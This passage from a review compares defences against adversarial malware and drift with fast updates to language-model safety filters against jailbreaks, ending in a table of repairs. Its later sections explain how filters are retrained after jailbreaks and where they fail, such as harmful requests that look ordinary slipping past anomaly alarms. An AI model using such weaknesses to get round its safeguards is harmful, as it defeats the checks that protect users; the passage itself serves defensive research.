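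Li and colleagues attribute the lost detection to replacing the old malware in the training data with altered files. The network was no longer trained on ordinary old malware, and the changes were too specific to each file to help it much in detecting new malware. The researchers did not test training on both the original and the altered old files, which might have avoided much of the loss.

Attack success rates count only malware that the detector would otherwise have caught, so they need to be combined with the detection rate. The undefended detector catches 70.3% of malware and loses 12.9% of that under the file attack, so it still catches about 61%. Training on altered new malware raises this to 66%, but altering the old malware as well lowers it to 30%. That last configuration has the lowest attack success rate, yet it catches about half as much attacked malware as the undefended detector.

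These products are approximate because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine configurations had detected. This makes the configurations comparable, but it leaves mostly malware that is easy to detect, so the success rates on all detected malware could be higher. Some of the samples were also small. At the strictest threshold, the September test had only 54 files, so each file counted for almost two percentage points. The file attack's success rate against the undefended detector varied between months with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so differences of two or three points in that column mean little.

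### Robustness to one attack did not transfer

Training on altered images gave no consistent protection against the file attack, whose success rates ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. The image attack still succeeded every time after training on altered files.

Protection also depended on the size of the changes. Networks trained on changes of 2 steps lost most of their robustness when the attack could use 8, and the attack's success rate rose to between 76% and almost 100%. Training on larger changes restored much of the robustness but lowered the detection of unaltered malware by 10 to 13 points on average. An operator thus has to guess both the type and the strength of the next attack, and preparing for a strong one reduces detection even if no attack comes.

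The file attack's low success rate on the undefended detector may not apply to other detectors. As a check, Li and colleagues ran the same attack on a network that reads a program's raw bytes, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that AdvDA's image network overlooks small, local changes to a file. Such changes would then barely move the score, which would leave the attack with little information to guide its search. Li and colleagues did not test a much longer search, which they consider impractical for a real attacker because the attack is already slow.

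To cover both attacks, they propose running two differently trained detectors and flagging a file if either one does. They have not tested this. It could raise the false-positive rate, since two detectors that each flag 1% of clean files could together flag up to 2%. Stricter thresholds could keep the total at 1%, but each detector would then miss more malware.

### Quick additions compared with retraining

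When data drift without an attack, the operator can either make a quick addition to the existing model or retrain it fully. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) compared the two in *FARM* on a related task, sorting Windows malware into families rather than separating malicious files from clean ones.

FARM's encoder turns each file into 32 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Its training uses groups of three files: a file a, another file p from the same family and a file n from a different one. The loss for each group is

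max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

where D is the squared distance between two points and α is a margin. If D(a, p) is 1, D(a, n) is 1.5 and α is 1, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the file from the other family is further away than the one from the same family by at least the margin. A second loss term makes the encoder keep enough information to reconstruct the original file features.

If a new file's point lies too far from every known group, FARM treats the file as drifted and stores it. Once at least ten stored files form a dense cluster, FARM averages their points into a prototype for the new family. It then assigns each incoming file to the family with the nearest prototype or group centre. This few-shot adaptation leaves the encoder unchanged. After collecting about 100 files from the new family, FARM retrains the encoder on the old and new files.

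Guldemir and colleagues tested this on eight families that they had left out of training. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of files assigned to a family that belong there) with recall (the share of the family's files that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Few-shot adaptation gave an average F1 of 0.85, and retraining raised it to 0.94. Most of the improvement was in recall, which rose from 0.78 to 0.89.

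More than half of the gain came from one family, vobfus, whose F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.99. Without vobfus, the average F1 would have risen from about 0.89 to 0.93. Vobfus often installs malware from two families that were in the training data, and the encoder placed its files close to theirs, so FARM recognised only 20% of vobfus files as unfamiliar, compared with 84% for the eight families together. A prototype cannot separate files that the encoder has placed together, just as a score correction cannot separate files with the same score, but retraining moved these files apart. Retraining made almost no difference for another family, virut, whose F1 went from 0.83 to 0.82.

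FARM can also add a prototype to a known family whose newer files have changed. This raised average F1 on such families from 0.90 to 0.95. The largest gain was from 0.72 to 0.86, while three families that had hardly drifted gained almost nothing.

Ten labelled files per family seem reasonable for a first response. In a separate test with all eight new families, accuracy was 65% with one labelled file per family, 75% with five, 77% with ten and 78% with twenty. Retraining has to wait for more files but requires little extra labelling, because FARM can collect the files automatically by assigning each one to the nearest prototype. Some assignments will be wrong; about 6% of the files that FARM assigned to the vobfus family did not belong to it. Guldemir and colleagues tested no attacks, so it is unknown how well FARM would work if someone deliberately sent misleading files to be collected.

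### Retraining on a schedule or only after drift

Operators also have to decide how often to retrain. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared never retraining, retraining on every new batch, and retraining only when a monitor detects drift. They trained classifiers to tell one Android malware family from another, using five families in 20 combinations of a drifting family and a comparison family.

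They divided each drifting family into batches of 50 files in date order. The monitor that did best overall uses a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the region where most of a batch lies. It then calculates the ratio of files outside that region to files inside it for the next batch. If the ratio rises from 5/45 (0.11) in one batch to 15/35 (0.43) in the next, and the operator has set the limit for a change at 0.2, the rise of 0.32 triggers retraining. Another monitor checks whether clusters in the data have become more or less distinct, and a third applies a statistical test for a difference between two batches.

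The table gives the average accuracy for a small neural network, with typical settings for each monitor.

| When the model retrains | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| When clusters change | 94.8% | 58% |
| When the share of outliers changes | 94.9% | 65% |
| When a statistical test finds a difference | 93.8% | 69% |
| On every batch | 96.7% | none |

Retraining about a third as often thus recovered most of the accuracy lost to drift. Berruz Chungata and colleagues present the benefit as less computation, but needing fewer labels could matter more, because a batch that is not used for retraining does not have to be labeled.

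The experiment favours retraining. Each new model trained on 30 files from a batch and was tested on the other 20, as if labels arrived immediately. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose the models' settings using the test files, because they had too few files for a separate validation set. They describe the results as an upper bound. Since all three schedules shared this advantage, the comparison between them is more reliable than the accuracy figures.

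The comparison family supplied the same 20 test files every time, so half of each test never drifted. The monitor's task was also easier than in practice, because every batch came from one known malware family. A live detector receives clean files mixed with many kinds of malware, and a monitor can miss a campaign in that mixture, as in the four-band example. A system that retrains only after an alarm would then keep the old model for the whole campaign.

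### Fast updates for language-model filters

Companies that offer language models often put a separate classifier, or filter, in front of them to block harmful requests. A jailbreak is a request written to make the model produce harmful content it would normally refuse. A jailbreak that also gets past the filter is an evasion attack on the filter.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter can learn to block a new type of jailbreak from a few examples. They used six types, each in a version the defender had seen and a variant it had not. In a step they call proliferation, a language model wrote up to 1,000 further examples of each type, which imitated the observed ones but asked for different harmful content. Some of these were poor imitations, but the method still worked.

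They compared five ways of using the examples:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of the filter, itself a language model, on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests.
- An embedding classifier turns each request into a list of numbers and applies logistic regression, which combines them into one probability.
- Few-shot prompting leaves the filter's weights alone and shows it the five known attacks most similar to the new request.
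- Text patterns, written by a language model, block any request that matches one of them.
- A defensive suffix is a short reminder that the system adds to the request before the main model reads it.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each type of attack, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% on the seen versions and 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over three language models. If half of all attacks had succeeded before the update, 0.2% of the seen versions and 3.2% of the unseen variants would succeed after it. Text patterns also cut the success rate of the seen versions more than fifteenfold, but they and the embedding classifier lost more of their effect on unseen variants than fine-tuning and few-shot prompting did.

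The generated examples accounted for much of the improvement. With one observed example per attack type and no generated examples, 12% of attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned filter across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of generated examples. Adding generated examples also roughly halved the attack success rate against text patterns and the embedding classifier, but helped the defensive suffix little. Using a more capable language model to write the examples lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, but hardly helped the other methods.

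Peng and colleagues also measured how often each system refused harmless requests. Refusals increased with all five methods, by an amount the researchers call acceptable. The increase was smallest for fine-tuning, after which they set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data at its previous level. The harmless test requests came from the same collection as those used for training, and the original filter had probably never seen that collection. The good result may therefore come partly from the filter learning what requests in that collection look like, and refusals could rise more on other kinds of request.

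The unseen variants imitate attackers who modify a known method, but Peng and colleagues chose them beforehand. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the defender updates the filter might exploit weaknesses in that process. The approach also assumes that the defender can recognise attacks after they succeed, which is too late where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. The study does not measure how long this recognition takes.

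### What defenders have reported since

Later work has tried to make these updates routine. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for requests unlike its training data and updates itself on them. In tests with successive types of jailbreak, the filter blocked attacks at its highest rate after a median of two update steps, although one type took 38. After the last update, its median F1 on familiar requests was 85%, the highest among the methods compared. Update steps measure how much training the filter needs, excluding the time needed to discover and label an attack.

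*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work. Previously, staff spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat, discovering the attack, labelling examples and retraining the filter, and could handle only three or four threats a month. According to the paper, the new system adapts the filter in 16 to 24 hours and needs about two hours of staff time. In two months of use from April 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

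Staff first confirm that a threat is real and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training requests, half of them harmless. If the attack disguises harmful requests in an unusual style, the harmless requests use that style too, so that the filter does not learn to block the style itself. If the threat is a new harmful subject, the harmless requests are legitimate questions about that subject, such as how to stop gambling. The system then checks the examples and selects more of the kind that the current filter gets wrong, because a filter facing an unfamiliar threat tends to block almost everything that resembles the threat or let almost all of it through.

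The system also searches for harmful subjects that no one has reported. It measures how far each request lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and keeps the requests that lie further away than 99% of the training examples do. Staff review a group only once it contains at least 30 similar requests. This limits false alarms, but dozens of harmful requests may get through before anyone investigates.

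The reported 16 to 24 hours appear to start when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude the time needed to notice it. The figures also come from the company that sells the filter. For 14 of 15 threats, an update met the company's own standard for release, but this figure doesn't measure how well the updates work against attackers who studied each new version. Still, the account shows that a defender can retrain a small model on a new attack within a day when most of the labelling is automatic.

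Some defenders update on a fixed schedule instead. Every week or month, as the operator chooses, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published attack examples and research papers and adds them to the collections its filter consults. The operator doesn't have to wait for an attack on their own system, but the updates can't cover attacks that nobody has published.

Ming and colleagues also point out a weakness in updates that, like AdaptiveGuard's, depend on an alarm for unusual inputs. A harmful request that looks ordinary may not raise the alarm, and then the filter won't learn from it.

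### The measured repairs compared

The table collects the main measurements from this and earlier sections. Its rows come from different tasks, so a larger gain in one row does not make that repair better than another. "Delay" is the time from discovering an attack to having a repaired system, and "computing" is the computation the repair itself requires. A dash means no measurement or no usable figure.

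The delay column is almost empty because most researchers had every label from the start and measured only computing time. Clean accuracy is also missing from several rows, including the one for the score correction that Echauz and colleagues tested on malware.

| Repair | Labels needed | Delay | Computing | Attack tested | Accuracy regained | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score correction with reversals, Echauz and colleagues | Recent files of both classes | – | – | On the original detector | Partial, shown only as a curve | – |
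| ADP purifier, Croce and colleagues | None | – | 176 times as long per image | On the repaired system | 0% → 33.7% | – |
| TETRA, Blau and colleagues | None | – | 300 rounds of calculation per image | On the original classifier | 65.9% → 72.0% | 2.9 points |
| Tent with SAFER, Koziak and Guo | None | – | About 5 times as long per image | On a separate network | 37.6% → 79.8%, but 6–18% under an adaptive attack | None |
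| ATRM, Chen and colleagues | Original training set | – | Adversarial training for every batch | On the repaired system | 41.1% → 53.5%, compared with adversarial training | 1.0 point |
| Seven-step adversarial training, Liu and colleagues | Original training set | Done in advance | 30.9 hours | On the repaired system | 4.8% → 46.8% | 10.9 points |
| AdvRepair, Chi and colleagues | 200 attack examples and their originals | – | 75 seconds | The same 200 examples | All 200 corrected | 0.0 points |
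| AdvDA with small image changes, Li and colleagues | 500 files a month | – | 1.08 hours | On the repaired system | Attack success 100% → 3.7% | 1.3 points of malware detection |
| AdvDA with altered new malware, Li and colleagues | 500 files a month | – | 0.76 hours | On the repaired system | Attack success 12.9% → 5.1% | 0.3 points of malware detection |
| FARM prototypes, Guldemir and colleagues | 10 files per new family | – | – | None, drift only | F1 of 0.85 on new families | – |
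| FARM retraining, Guldemir and colleagues | About 100 files per new family, mostly labelled automatically | – | – | None, drift only | F1 of 0.94 on new families | – |
| Retraining after drift, Berruz Chungata and colleagues | 30 new files each time | – | 65% fewer retrainings than on every batch | None, drift only | 82.5% → 94.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned filter, Peng and colleagues | One example per attack type, plus harmless requests | – | One pass over 10,000–12,000 requests | Seen and unseen variants, chosen in advance | Attack success cut by 99.6% (seen) and 93.6% (unseen) | Small rise in refusals |
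| Sangfor's filter updates, Ming and colleagues | At least 30 examples per threat | 16–24 hours after confirmation | – | New threats in live use | 14 of 15 threats handled | – |
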